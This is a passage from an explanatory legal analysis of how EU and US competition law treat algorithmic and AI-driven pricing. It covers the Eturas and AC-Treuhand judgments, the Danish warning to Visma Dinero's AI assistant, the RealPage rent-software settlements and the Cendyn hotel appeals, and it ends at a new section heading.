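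In their commentary *Eturas* (2017), the competition lawyers Lawrance and Linsner read the judgment as requiring actual knowledge, which an authority may infer from circumstances. They point out that some agencies had admitted knowing about the cap, so the case gives little idea of what would prove knowledge without an admission. They also advise firms against turning a blind eye, since this might not protect them.

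The reasoning depends heavily on the message. Suppose Eturas had introduced the cap without announcing it. An agency that entered a 4 per cent discount and saw 3 per cent on its website would probably have noticed before long. If it also saw 3 per cent on other websites that used E-TURAS, it could have worked out that the system was treating everyone alike. An authority might persuade a court that an agency which saw all this and carried on had tacitly consented, but the case would be harder.

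Now suppose that there was no common system, and that each agency's own software had learned to offer a 3 per cent discount because rivals matched larger ones. The managers might know exactly what their competitors were charging, but firms may lawfully know that and adapt to it. No hub would have sent them a proposal, and there would be nobody to send an objection to. *Eturas* requires somebody at the firm to know about a common plan, which would not exist here.

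### When the intermediary is liable

Eturas was liable even though it did not compete with the agencies. A few months earlier, the Court of Justice of the European Union had established in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) that an outsider can break the rules on cartels. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that served trade associations and collected market statistics for them, had worked for producers of heat stabilisers who were fixing prices and sharing out customers in two product markets. It organised and actively took part in their meetings, supplied them with sales data, offered to mediate their disputes and encouraged them to compromise. The Commission fined it €174,000 for each of the two cartels.

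AC-Treuhand argued that the ban on anticompetitive agreements applied only to firms whose competition the agreement restricted, and that it had given up no freedom to compete because it sold no stabilisers. The Court answered that nothing in the treaty limits the ban to firms active in the affected market. Such a limit would prevent authorities from stopping an outsider that actively helped a cartel. The producers had paid AC-Treuhand for services whose purpose was to achieve their anticompetitive aims, and it had provided them "in full knowledge of the facts".

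The general test is somewhat broader than those facts. A participant must have intended to contribute to the others' common objectives. It must also either have known what they were doing or planning, or have been able to reasonably foresee it and been prepared to take the risk.

AC-Treuhand applies easily to Eturas, which proposed the cap, announced it and built it. It would be harder to apply to the supplier that helped GB eye configure its software to match Trod's prices, because liability would depend on whether the supplier understood why GB eye wanted that setting. It would be harder still to apply to a vendor whose customers have no common plan, even if its program ends up keeping all their prices high.

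### Shared software in the 2023 guidelines

The European Commission applied this case law to pricing software in its guidelines on horizontal cooperation agreements (2023), which explain how it assesses dealings between competitors. Firms may use algorithms to monitor competitors' prices and help set their own, as long as they do so independently. If firms use algorithms to agree on prices or other essential terms, the Commission calls this "collusion by code" and will typically treat it as a cartel, whatever the market conditions.

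For software that several competitors share, the source of the data matters most. Feeding public data into a program is lawful. But if competitors use the same IT company's pricing tool and it pools their commercially sensitive information, this "could amount to horizontal collusion". Current prices and future pricing intentions are among the most sensitive information. Averages that hide each firm's figures are less sensitive, unless they cover only a few firms that hold much of the market. In a very tight and stable oligopoly, even an average can reveal that a firm has cut prices, and the others may be able to retaliate against the whole market without knowing which firm did.

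The Commission sets a different condition for each participant in an indirect exchange:

| Participant | When it may be liable |
|---|---|
| A firm that supplies sensitive information | It agreed to or intended the disclosure to competitors, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk |
| A competitor that receives the information | It knew the anticompetitive aims of the supplier of the information and the intermediary, and intended to contribute to them |
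| The intermediary that passes it on | It intended to contribute to the participants' common aims, and knew of their conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk |

A firm is not liable if the intermediary passes on the firm's information without telling the firm, and the firm could not reasonably have foreseen this. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) notes that the Commission gives little further detail on shared pricing tools, so their users must rely on these general conditions.

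The conditions fit a conversation better than a program. A client of a pricing tool usually supplies data and receives recommendations based on other clients' data. An authority will probably find it easier to pursue the client as a supplier, because it then need only prove that the client could have foreseen the disclosure. But the vendor may never disclose anything in the ordinary sense. The Commission's remark about pooling suggests that it is enough for the data to influence the recommendations, and the CMA said so explicitly in 2026.

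The Commission also concludes in the guidelines that a firm remains liable when an algorithm determined its prices. It compares the algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's "direction or control". It adds that a pricing practice that is illegal offline will very probably be illegal online too.

By this comparison, a firm is answerable for what its AI agents do. If two firms' agents exchanged messages and settled on a price, the firms could hardly defend themselves by saying that no human had taken part, because they would be liable if two sales managers had done the same. But the comparison does not make it unlawful for an agent to do what a human employee may lawfully do, such as watch a rival's prices and decide not to start a price war.

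It is less clear whether the comparison extends to knowledge. Suppose a booking system announces a cap on discounts, and an AI agent that handles a travel agency's messages reads the notice and adjusts the prices without anyone at the agency seeing it. The agency arguably knew about the cap if the agent is like an employee, but if the agent is more like an unopened mailbox, the agency has the defence that some of the Lithuanian agencies used successfully. The Court had no reason to consider this question in 2016, and the answer would decide whether a firm could reduce its liability by delegating its correspondence to an AI agent.

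### The Danish warning to an accounting assistant

A Danish case from May 2026 shows how these rules apply to a current AI product. Visma Dinero sells accounting software to small businesses and was introducing an AI assistant to give them financial advice. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Visma Dinero's AI Assistant Had Potential to Harm Competition in Multiple Markets* (2026), the assistant could have given users too much detail about their competitors' costs and prices.

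The authority set out the facts in its formal letter to the company, *Indskærpelse vedrørende mulig informationsudveksling mellem konkurrenter via Dineros AI-baserede Assistent* (2026). Dinero's own advertising had drawn its attention. In May 2025 the company announced that its assistant would anonymously compare each customer's accounts with those of the other 99,000 businesses using Dinero. One example was a carpenter who charged 10 per cent less than the Copenhagen average and should consider charging more. The authority inspected Dinero's premises the following month.

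It found that the assistant calculated each user's hourly rate by dividing revenue by hours worked. The assistant showed the user how this compared with the typical rate for the same trade and region, and made similar comparisons for profit margins, marketing costs and rent. It sometimes recommended a price increase, taking into account how busy the business was and its reputation with customers. Dinero said it wanted to give small businesses better information, and that it used only anonymised data.

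A hypothetical example shows why the advice might matter more than the average. Five carpenters charge 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600 kroner an hour, so the average is 500. If the two cheapest follow advice to raise their prices to the average, the average rises to 530. Three carpenters now charge less than that, and if they also raise their prices to the average, it rises to 548. Repeating the advice pushes the average towards 600, although nobody's costs have changed, no carpenter has spoken to another, and the assistant has never revealed an individual price.

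Real carpenters would not all follow the advice, and some would lose customers if they did. In a trade with hundreds of small firms, any one could profit by keeping its prices low, and the others would hardly notice. The Commission's guidelines also treat averages across many firms as unlikely to restrict competition. The Danish authority, however, warned that even an average of public prices can coordinate competitors if it comes with encouragement to raise prices, particularly when each recipient knows the others are getting the same message. It did not consider it decisive whether anyone had followed the advice.

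In December 2025 the authority had told Dinero that, in its provisional view, the company and the test users had colluded by exchanging information about hourly rates and by raising those rates. It closed the case with a warning, without deciding whether they had colluded, because Dinero had switched off the comparisons after the inspection, only a limited number of test users had had access to them, and the market had not been affected. The warning is weak evidence of what a court would accept, but it did stop the product before its general launch.

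Bird & Bird's *When AI is too smart* describes an earlier Danish case against a digital platform that standardised its users' prices, although the users exchanged no information directly. Many of their offers were within 1 per cent of the platform's estimated market price. The Danish authority referred the case for criminal prosecution in 2020, and the platform accepted a fine in July 2021.

### The Commission's investigations

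The Commission has been slower to move from guidance to cases. It had already penalised firms that used software to detect retailers' price cuts and then pressed those retailers to keep to minimum prices, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. In those cases, the software only helped to enforce a restriction that people had imposed.

In July 2025 Linsey McCallum, a deputy director-general in the Commission's competition department, confirmed that several investigations into algorithmic pricing were under way. She did not name the companies or sectors, according to Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels*. In October the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Algorithmic Pricing Emerges as Enforcement Priority for EU and UK Antitrust Regulators* (2025) described algorithmic pricing as an enforcement priority for both the Commission and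 the CMA.

McCallum gave more detail at a conference in Washington in March 2026. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, she spoke of a "large-scale exercise" on pricing algorithms that had picked up apparent "red flags", possibly including anomalous prices. She stressed that the Commission does not have to prove an agreement, and that EU law can also cover algorithms that facilitate contact between competitors.

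Her argument is sound for shared tools, but it leaves out software that reacts only to public prices. With such software, the Commission could use an anomaly to decide where to look for contact between the firms, but it might find none. Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe*, a law-firm memo from around the time of her speech, noted that the Commission had not yet made any of its investigations public. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether they involved shared data or something new.

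### Collective dominance without an agreement

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and does not require contact between firms. Several firms can be dominant together if they act as one in the market and can largely ignore competitors and customers. The European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* records that on 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors, replacing guidance from 2009. *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, by the law firm White & Case, notes that the final version has an expanded chapter on collective dominance, particularly where it arises from tacit collusion.

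In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), collective dominance requires neither an agreement nor structural links between the firms. It can arise from tacit coordination, which the Commission assesses through four conditions taken largely from merger cases:

1. The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, for instance by following a market leader.
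2. Each can observe whether the others are keeping to it.
3. Each expects that departing from it would not pay, because the others would respond.
4. Neither outside competitors nor customers are strong enough to upset the arrangement.

These are close to the economic conditions for collusion in general. Under the third, an authority need not prove that anyone threatened or punished a rival, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough, as in the grim trigger strategy.

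Software can help satisfy the conditions. Coordination is normally easier between firms with similar costs and market shares, but the Commission says that algorithms supplied by platforms or other third parties may make it possible even between dissimilar firms. It adds that AI and algorithms can let firms observe each other in markets that would otherwise be opaque. It acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but suggests that the spread of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

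Collective dominance is lawful in itself. Suppose three ferry companies on the same route each use their own pricing software, and the programs have learned to match price increases and respond to every discount. An authority that proved all four conditions would have shown that the companies were collectively dominant, but to find an infringement it would still have to identify an abuse. Under the guidelines, this means conduct that departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding competitors.

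High fares alone would not be an exclusionary abuse, since they make the route more attractive to a newcomer. If a fourth company arrived and the three signed the travel agents to exclusive contracts, that could be an abuse. Not all three would have to take part, provided the conduct was a manifestation of their joint position. The authority would generally not have to prove intent, which removes an obstacle in cases about self-learning software. It would have to do so in some predatory pricing cases, so a program that had learned to drive out newcomers with temporary losses might be harder to pursue than its effects would suggest.

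The guidelines therefore cover coordination without agreement as a source of market power, but their rules on abuse deal with excluding competitors. Article 102 itself also prohibits exploitative abuses, including excessive prices, and the Commission says its approach to dominance is relevant to those too. An authority could in principle argue that the ferry companies were collectively dominant and that their fares were unlawfully high. This argument would cover the harm people fear from self-learning algorithms without requiring a message, shared data or a guilty manager.

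The authority would then have to decide what fare was too high, the task that Posner thought would turn American courts into price regulators. It might also struggle to tell the companies what to change, since each could reply that it had only responded to the others. The EU courts are not bound by the Commission's reading and may take a narrower view of collective dominance. National law may offer a more direct remedy in some countries. In Germany, for example, the competition authority can act after a sector inquiry without first proving an infringement.

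## RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company under the Sherman Act, and in January 2025 they added six large property managers as defendants. Unlike Eturas, which had only capped discounts, RealPage calculated prices. According to the Department, it used confidential data from landlords who were competing for the same tenants. The federal claims against RealPage ended in a settlement that specifies which data a shared pricing program may use and at what stage.

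### From lease data to a recommended rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, calls RealPage the largest provider of commercial pricing software for ordinary American apartment buildings with at least five units. Two of RealPage's three products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, draw on confidential data from many landlords. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), uses data that each landlord enters, which has sometimes included confidential information too.

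RealPage pulled its data from the separate software that landlords use to collect rent, manage leases and track repairs. It obtained rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages more than 240,000 flats, describes landlords supplying such information daily.

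Anyone can look up a building's advertised rent. RealPage also had data on what tenants had actually agreed to pay, how many were about to leave and how many people had applied. A landlord normally has to guess these things about a competing building, and if it suspects that the other building is half empty, it may cut its own rents first.

AIRM uses three models to predict what tenants will do:

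- AI Demand estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat at a particular property.
- AI Supply I estimates how likely a tenant is to renew an expiring lease before the landlord has approved a renewal rent.
- AI Supply II makes the same estimate once the landlord has approved a renewal rent, and takes that rent into account.

The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand for each floor plan, a group of similar flats in one building. It also uses a target for how many flats the landlord should have let by a given date. If it predicts too few tenants to meet the target, it may recommend a lower rent. How much lower depends on a "market response curve", an estimate of how demand for the floor plan changes with its price. The software then applies further rules, recommends a rent for the floor plan and calculates prices for individual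 flats.

A new building has too little history to estimate such a curve. RealPage could instead use data from another property, or a synthetic curve it had built without any lease data. Two competing buildings could therefore get the same estimate of how their tenants would react to a rent increase.

### Guardrails, advisers and meetings

The Department objected in particular to "guardrails", rules that override the software's ordinary calculation. It alleged that these rules tended to push rents above the competitive level.

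In the clearest example, the software derived a range of market rents from competitors' data. It would not recommend a rent below the bottom of the range, but it could recommend one above the top. The Department called this a hard floor and a soft ceiling. A "sold-out" guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. The "governor" limited how far a recommendation could move from the previous day's. A governor that allows bigger increases than cuts lets rents rise faster than they fall.

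RealPage could also change the target number of leases. If a landlord has ten flats to let but the target is nine leases, the software is less likely to recommend a discount.

Landlords could turn on auto-accept, which put a recommended rent into effect without anyone's approval if it fell within set limits. Others worked with RealPage's pricing advisers, who helped them configure the software and set rents. RealPage and landlords also collected information about competing buildings by phone and email. The software used these "market surveys" to work out where a floor plan stood in its local market.

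RealPage also held meetings for users of AIRM and YieldStar. According to the Department, competing landlords used them to discuss pricing strategies and market trends based on confidential data. This allegation mattered because it concerned what the landlords knew. A travel agency in *Eturas* could say that it had never opened the message about the cap, but a landlord that sat on a RealPage user committee would have found it harder to claim it did not know where the recommendations came from. The Department also alleged that RealPage and the landlords compared the software's effect on prices to "a rising tide" that raises all ships.

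### The Department's three claims

The Department's first claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act was that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage. In the Willow Bridge statement, it reasons that landlords who cannot see each other's confidential data are more likely to compete hard for tenants. The Department also had to argue that the landlords were big enough for the exchange to matter. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported. That would leave the landlords of many other buildings free to offer lower rents, although some tenants might not consider those buildings good substitutes.

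Also under Section 1, the Department claimed that landlords had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. It pointed to each landlord's agreement with RealPage and to the combined effect of these agreements. The Department said that by using AIRM or YieldStar as designed, landlords aligned their rents and also how they priced amenities, managed occupancy and responded to the market. According to the headings of the amended complaint, which the Justice Department (2026) later reprinted, the software also discouraged discounts and negotiation, and used competitors' data to manage when leases expired. A landlord has less need to cut rents if it avoids having many empty flats when its competitors do.

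The remaining claim concerned the market for pricing software and fell under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to. The Department alleged that RealPage's huge store of landlords' data shut out rival software companies, because they could compete only by making similar agreements with landlords. On this theory, RealPage harmed both tenants and vendors whose programs recommended rents without confidential data.

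### How much rents rose, and RealPage's answer

The Department's impact statement does not quantify the harm. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, does. They worked out which managers had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019, modelled how tenants choose between buildings, and tested whether observed rents were better explained by each manager maximising its own profit or by managers using the software pricing as if they also cared about each other's profits. The data fit the second explanation better, and they estimated that this coordination had added about $25 a month to the average rent of an affected flat. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher figure of $70 a month for flats priced by algorithm, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023.

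Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times than other buildings did. This favors RealPage because it suggests that the software helped landlords respond to demand, which a court would have to weigh against any coordination.

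RealPage denied breaking the law. When it settled, its lawyer Stephen Weissman said that it wanted to avoid lengthy litigation and that the Justice Department had agreed to "bless the legality" of its past and planned product changes, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. One such change, in 2024, let customers remove confidential data from the calculation of recommended rents, Common Dreams reported. The change helps RealPage show that its product can work without competitors' confidential data, but it also makes it harder to argue that landlords ever needed that data.

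### Data that the software may use when it sets a rent

On 24 November 2025 the Department and RealPage proposed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order without finding that anyone broke the law. Its main innovation was to treat model training (building or adjusting a model from data) separately from runtime operation (using the finished model to produce a particular recommendation).

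Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage must stop using other landlords' confidential data while its pricing software is running for a landlord. It may still use that landlord's own records and public data about competitors. Public data includes the asking rents, advertised discounts and availability that a building publishes or would give to anyone plausibly looking for a flat. The rents tenants actually pay and the building's occupancy rate are normally confidential.

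RealPage kept two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage may use confidential data from another owner's property. That property must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing owners in the new building's area. For example, RealPage could use data from a Denver property for a new building in Charlotte, but it could not then use that data for a competing owner's building in Charlotte. Competing buildings in the same area may not share a synthetic curve either.

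RealPage may also keep using market surveys from before 30 September 2024, but may not carry out new ones. The Department allowed the use of old surveys to avoid disrupting parts of the software that it did not consider a threat. These surveys will become less useful as they age.

### Data that RealPage may use for training

The rules on training are looser. RealPage may train on other landlords' confidential data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. For example, if RealPage introduces a model on 1 December 2026, it may use data from a one-year lease that began on 1 November 2025, but not from an 18-month lease that began the same day, because that lease would still be active.

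As a shortcut, every lease in a database backup at least 16 months old counts as inactive. A two-year lease in a backup from July 2025 would therefore be usable even though it had months left to run. The Department considered the risk small because only about 7 per cent of American leases last longer than a year.

The judgment further restricts the use of rental prices. RealPage may use other landlords' confidential rents to train only one model, AI Supply II, which needs renewal offers to predict whether tenants will accept them. It may not use those rents to calculate a market rent or a building's rank within its market.

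The judgment allows RealPage's three existing models to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. It bars any future model trained on other landlords' confidential data from identifying geographic effects narrower than the whole country. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint, so a statewide pattern should reveal little about competition in one city. This reasoning is less convincing for small jurisdictions such as the District of Columbia, which the judgment counts as a state although it is only part of the Washington metropolitan area.

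### Why separate the two stages?

A landlord can learn from current data that a competitor across the street is nearly full and has stopped offering discounts. Data from two years ago, combined across a state, is more useful for estimating how tenants usually respond to a higher renewal rent. If the harm comes from knowing what competitors are doing now, it makes sense to ban current data but let RealPage learn from old data.

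The separation is also practical to enforce, because an inspector can trace which databases feed a model and check the dates of the leases in them. It would be much harder to prove that a trained model has learned nothing that helps landlords coordinate.

Models trained on old data can still produce a common pricing strategy. After retraining, competing landlords may use the same models, and the software may respond to the same public asking rents every day. Two neighbouring buildings with similar vacancies would tend to receive similar advice. This is not necessarily collusion, but it could become tacit collusion if the software also accounted for how competitors would respond to a price cut. Restrictions on the age and location of training data would not prevent that.

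The rules are stricter for a program that keeps learning. The judgment defines training as any analysis of data to create or adjust a model, so an algorithm that updated itself each night from every landlord's results would count as training. RealPage would have to wait at least a year before using other landlords' confidential results for these updates.

### Limits on the software and on RealPage's staff

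The judgment also changes the guardrails. A governor must allow increases and cuts of the same percentage, which the landlord must choose. RealPage must let landlords set the software so that recommendations can fall as far below the market range as they can rise above it. The sold-out guardrail may use only the building's own information. RealPage may not reduce the target number of leases, except by rounding it to a whole number.

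Landlords may still use auto-accept, but each must set its own limits for it. RealPage may not require or pay them to accept recommendations, make it harder to reject one, or reward its own staff for getting landlords to accept. These terms protect a landlord's freedom to reject the software's recommendations, but they will have less effect if landlords find it convenient to accept them.

Pricing advisers may not use other landlords' confidential data when advising a client, and must confirm each year, under penalty of perjury, that they have complied. RealPage may still hold user meetings about how the software works, but not about pricing strategies or about market trends based on confidential data. Its antitrust compliance officer must attend these meetings or send someone trained in antitrust law. If anyone raises a forbidden topic, the officer must report the discussion to the Department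 and hand over the documents.

### One flat before and after

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the change to the market range can affect rents. A landlord has ten identical flats to let and asks $2,000 a month for each. Each 1 per cent cut in rent brings in 2.5 per cent more tenants, and each 1 per cent rise loses 2.5 per cent. In a slow month, the software forecasts only eight tenants at $2,000. Filling all ten flats requires 25 per cent more tenants, so the rent should fall by 10 per cent, to $1,800. In a busy month, the software forecasts 16 tenants at $2,000, so it can raise the rent by 15 per cent, to $2,300, and still fill the building.

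Before the settlement, the software derives a market range of $1,900 to $2,200 from competitors' confidential rents. Afterwards, it derives $1,950 to $2,250 from public asking rents, which are slightly higher because they leave out private discounts. The landlord lets recommendations go up to 10 per cent beyond the range in either direction. The example omits the governor.

| | Slow month | Busy month |
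|---|---|---|
| Rent that would fill ten flats | $1,800 | $2,300 |
| Limits before | No lower than $1,900 | None |
| Recommendation before | $1,900 | $2,300 |
| Limits after | No lower than $1,755 | No higher than $2,475 |
| Recommendation after | $1,800 | $2,300 |

The average recommendation over the two months falls from $2,100 to $2,050. The old rules limited only the cut in the slow month, so the entire saving comes from that month and a tenant who arrives in the busy month pays the same as before.

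The landlord also loses money by following the old rule in the slow month. At $1,900 it lets nine flats and collects $17,100 a month, but at $1,800 it would let all ten and collect $18,000. Landlords as a group might still benefit, because the floor discourages them from undercutting each other.

Under the new rules, landlords can still choose settings that avoid discounts. If this landlord allowed no departure from the public range, the software would recommend $1,950 in the slow month, $50 more than before the settlement. But RealPage may no longer build the one-sided limit into everyone's software.

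### The monitor and the missing penalty

A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the Department can add up to 18 months. The Department selects the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays the monitor's costs. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models and how the software sets rents. RealPage may not retaliate against employees who talk to the monitor. The judgment lasts seven years, but the Department can end it after four.

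The monitor reports to the Department each year, and the Department generally may not share the reports outside the executive branch, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. This confidentiality protects RealPage's trade secrets, but tenants and researchers may never learn whether the new rules changed the recommendations, and it limits what regulators elsewhere can learn from an unusual experiment.

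RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). Tenants can claim three times their losses in private lawsuits under federal antitrust law, but they can't use the judgment as proof that RealPage broke that law. The Department mainly gained the restrictions, the inspections and RealPage's promise to help it pursue the landlords, including by making up to 25 employees available for interviews.

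### What the critics wanted to know

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the deal a "sham settlement" and said that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. If landlords have agreed to let one program align their rents, using old or public data should not excuse them. The Department had itself alleged an agreement to align prices, separately from its allegation that information was exchanged. The settlement addresses the alleged agreement by changing the software's features, but it still allows competing landlords to use one vendor that reads all their advertised rents.

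The Department's stated principle is instead that firms should not base prices on insight from competitors' confidential data. This fits existing law, which allows firms to watch each other's public prices, and it gives RealPage a rule it can follow. But it leaves open how the law should treat a shared program that raises rents using only public data. Some states and cities have passed their own laws on rent-setting software. RealPage won a preliminary injunction against New York's law, and in October 2026 the state asked the court to vacate the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

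The American Antitrust Institute raised a narrower problem in its comment to the Department, AAI (2026). The ban on using confidential data in runtime operation does not cover "owner inputted data", meaning information a landlord enters about somebody else's building. RealPage may not train models on this data or pass it to other landlords, but the ban's wording appears to let the software use it to price that landlord's own flats.

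A manager could call a competitor, ask what its tenants actually pay, and enter the answer into the software. The call itself might violate the Sherman Act, and RealPage has to tell its customers that it is not seeking such information. The recommendation could still draw on the competitor's confidential rent, although the Department's impact statement says that recommendations will use only a landlord's own confidential data and public information. AAI asked how much of this data RealPage could use and how that use fit the Department's principles. It also asked how the individual terms would stop RealPage from continuing to help landlords coordinate.

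The Justice Department received eight public comments on the settlement and stood by it in its response, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), published on 8 May. In its earlier impact statement, the Department had explained that settling avoided the time, cost and uncertainty of a trial, in which it would have sought similar restrictions. That is a good reason to accept an imperfect rule, but it does not show that the exception for owner-inputted data is harmless.

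The federal court in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the Tunney Act, which governs these settlements, a court asks whether the agreement falls "within the reaches of the public interest". The government has wide discretion over what to accept, so the judge did not have to decide whether the critics had a better plan.

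### The landlords' settlements

Cortland was the first landlord to settle with the Department, in January 2025. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 flats, agreed terms in August 2025, and the court entered the judgment on 2 March 2026. According to Courthouse News, Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars Greystar from using software that draws on competitors' confidential data when it sets a rent, or whose models were trained on such data, however old. But Greystar may use any RealPage product that complies with RealPage's own judgment, which permits some training of this kind. Other vendors can certify that they meet either standard. RealPage's looser standard may therefore become the effective limit on the software Greystar uses.

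The judgment also forbids Greystar to agree "expressly or tacitly" with a competing landlord to use a particular pricing product. Two landlords might adopt the same program because each expects it to keep the other's rents up, and the data rules would not prevent this if the program used only public information. The ban on agreements covers this case, but a court would still need evidence that the landlords had agreed.

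LivCor reached a proposed settlement with the Department in December 2025 and a separate one with the nine states in June 2026. The states' agreement, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), requires LivCor to pay them $7 million but includes no admission of liability. The court entered the judgment in June, as MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported. LivCor has its own pricing software, and may train demand and supply models on combined data from the properties it serves, but not on their combined rents, discounts or occupancy. RealPage's restriction, by contrast, depends partly on the age of the data.

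Willow Bridge's proposed settlement followed on 6 July 2026. The company also has its own software, RaMI, which may not use outside landlords' confidential data, even for training. Willow Bridge also may not combine rents or occupancy from clients with different owners, which prevents a manager from playing RealPage's role among its own clients. It may license RaMI to others if the product meets conditions on its data and features. The Department thinks such licensing could increase competition between software vendors.

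The proposed judgment also states that a paid subscription alone does not make information confidential, which the Justice Department clarified in its definition of public data. Landlords can therefore buy some market data without breaching the rules. A data service that only large landlords can afford might still let them see more about each other than tenants can. Pinnacle, another large property manager, reached its own settlement with the Department in September, and the Department filed a further *Competitive Impact Statement* on it.

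### The states and the tenants

The federal settlement did not end the states' case against RealPage. North Carolina told WSOC-TV in May 2026 that its claims were still active. RealPage later argued that its deal with the Department left the states with nothing to sue over. In September, a group of states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The states could win financial penalties as well as further restrictions, because their laws can allow such penalties.

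Tenants had already sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, and a federal court in Tennessee handled the cases together. The settlements created a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. They cover people who paid rent at a property with a licence for RealPage's pricing software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices.

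The fund is less than a tenth of the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate of the cost to tenants in 2023 alone. This gap does not show that the estimate was wrong or the settlements unfair. Plaintiffs accept less than their claimed losses when they might lose at trial, and defendants may pay to avoid the risk of triple damages. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that the court found the settlements fair and adequate in a filing of 15 October 2026.

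In July the Tennessee judge ruled that the tenants' deals barred the attorneys general of Washington, DC, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and the state of Washington from bringing claims on behalf of their residents. The attorneys general could still seek civil fines and orders against RealPage and landlords, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In October he refused to let state attorneys general join settlement negotiations but said he would consider their objections to the terms, as Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reported.

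Some authorities have continued to settle separately. In July, Law360's *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case* reported that Greystar had settled with Kentucky. In September, the District of Columbia announced settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

### What no court has decided

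By December 2026 no court had held a trial on whether RealPage and its customers broke the Sherman Act, so none had decided at trial whether landlords knowingly agreed to align their rents or whether the software raised rents. The Department's claim that RealPage unlawfully monopolised pricing software also ended without a verdict.

RealPage's lawyer may be right that the Department accepts the company's new product design, but the judgment does not establish that the design is lawful for everyone. Another vendor cannot assume that a court will accept 12-month-old training data in a different industry. The Department says the terms depend on the facts of the rental market and how landlords use the software. A year-old price might still be current in a market with five-year contracts, while data could be useless to a competitor within days if prices change every hour.

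No court in the RealPage litigation has decided after a trial whether competing landlords may all follow the same pricing program if it uses only public data and each building's own records. Two federal appeals courts have considered related questions in cases about hotel software.

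## Two appeals over the same hotel pricing software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the same pricing software, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Nevada, California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, revived the Atlantic City case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

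The vendor in both cases was Cendyn, which in 2019 bought Rainmaker, a set of programs that forecast demand and recommend room rates. Both groups of guests relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The most important difference was what each group alleged Cendyn did with the hotels' confidential data.

Neither court decided whether any hotel had fixed prices. A defendant in an American civil case can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. The judge then assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they make an unlawful agreement plausible. The allegations don't have to make an agreement probable, but they must create a reasonable expectation that discovery will produce evidence of one. The plaintiffs in the text-messaging case survived a motion to dismiss and still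 lost. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the judges stressed that they were drawing no conclusions about how Cendyn's software actually works.

### What the Las Vegas guests did not allege

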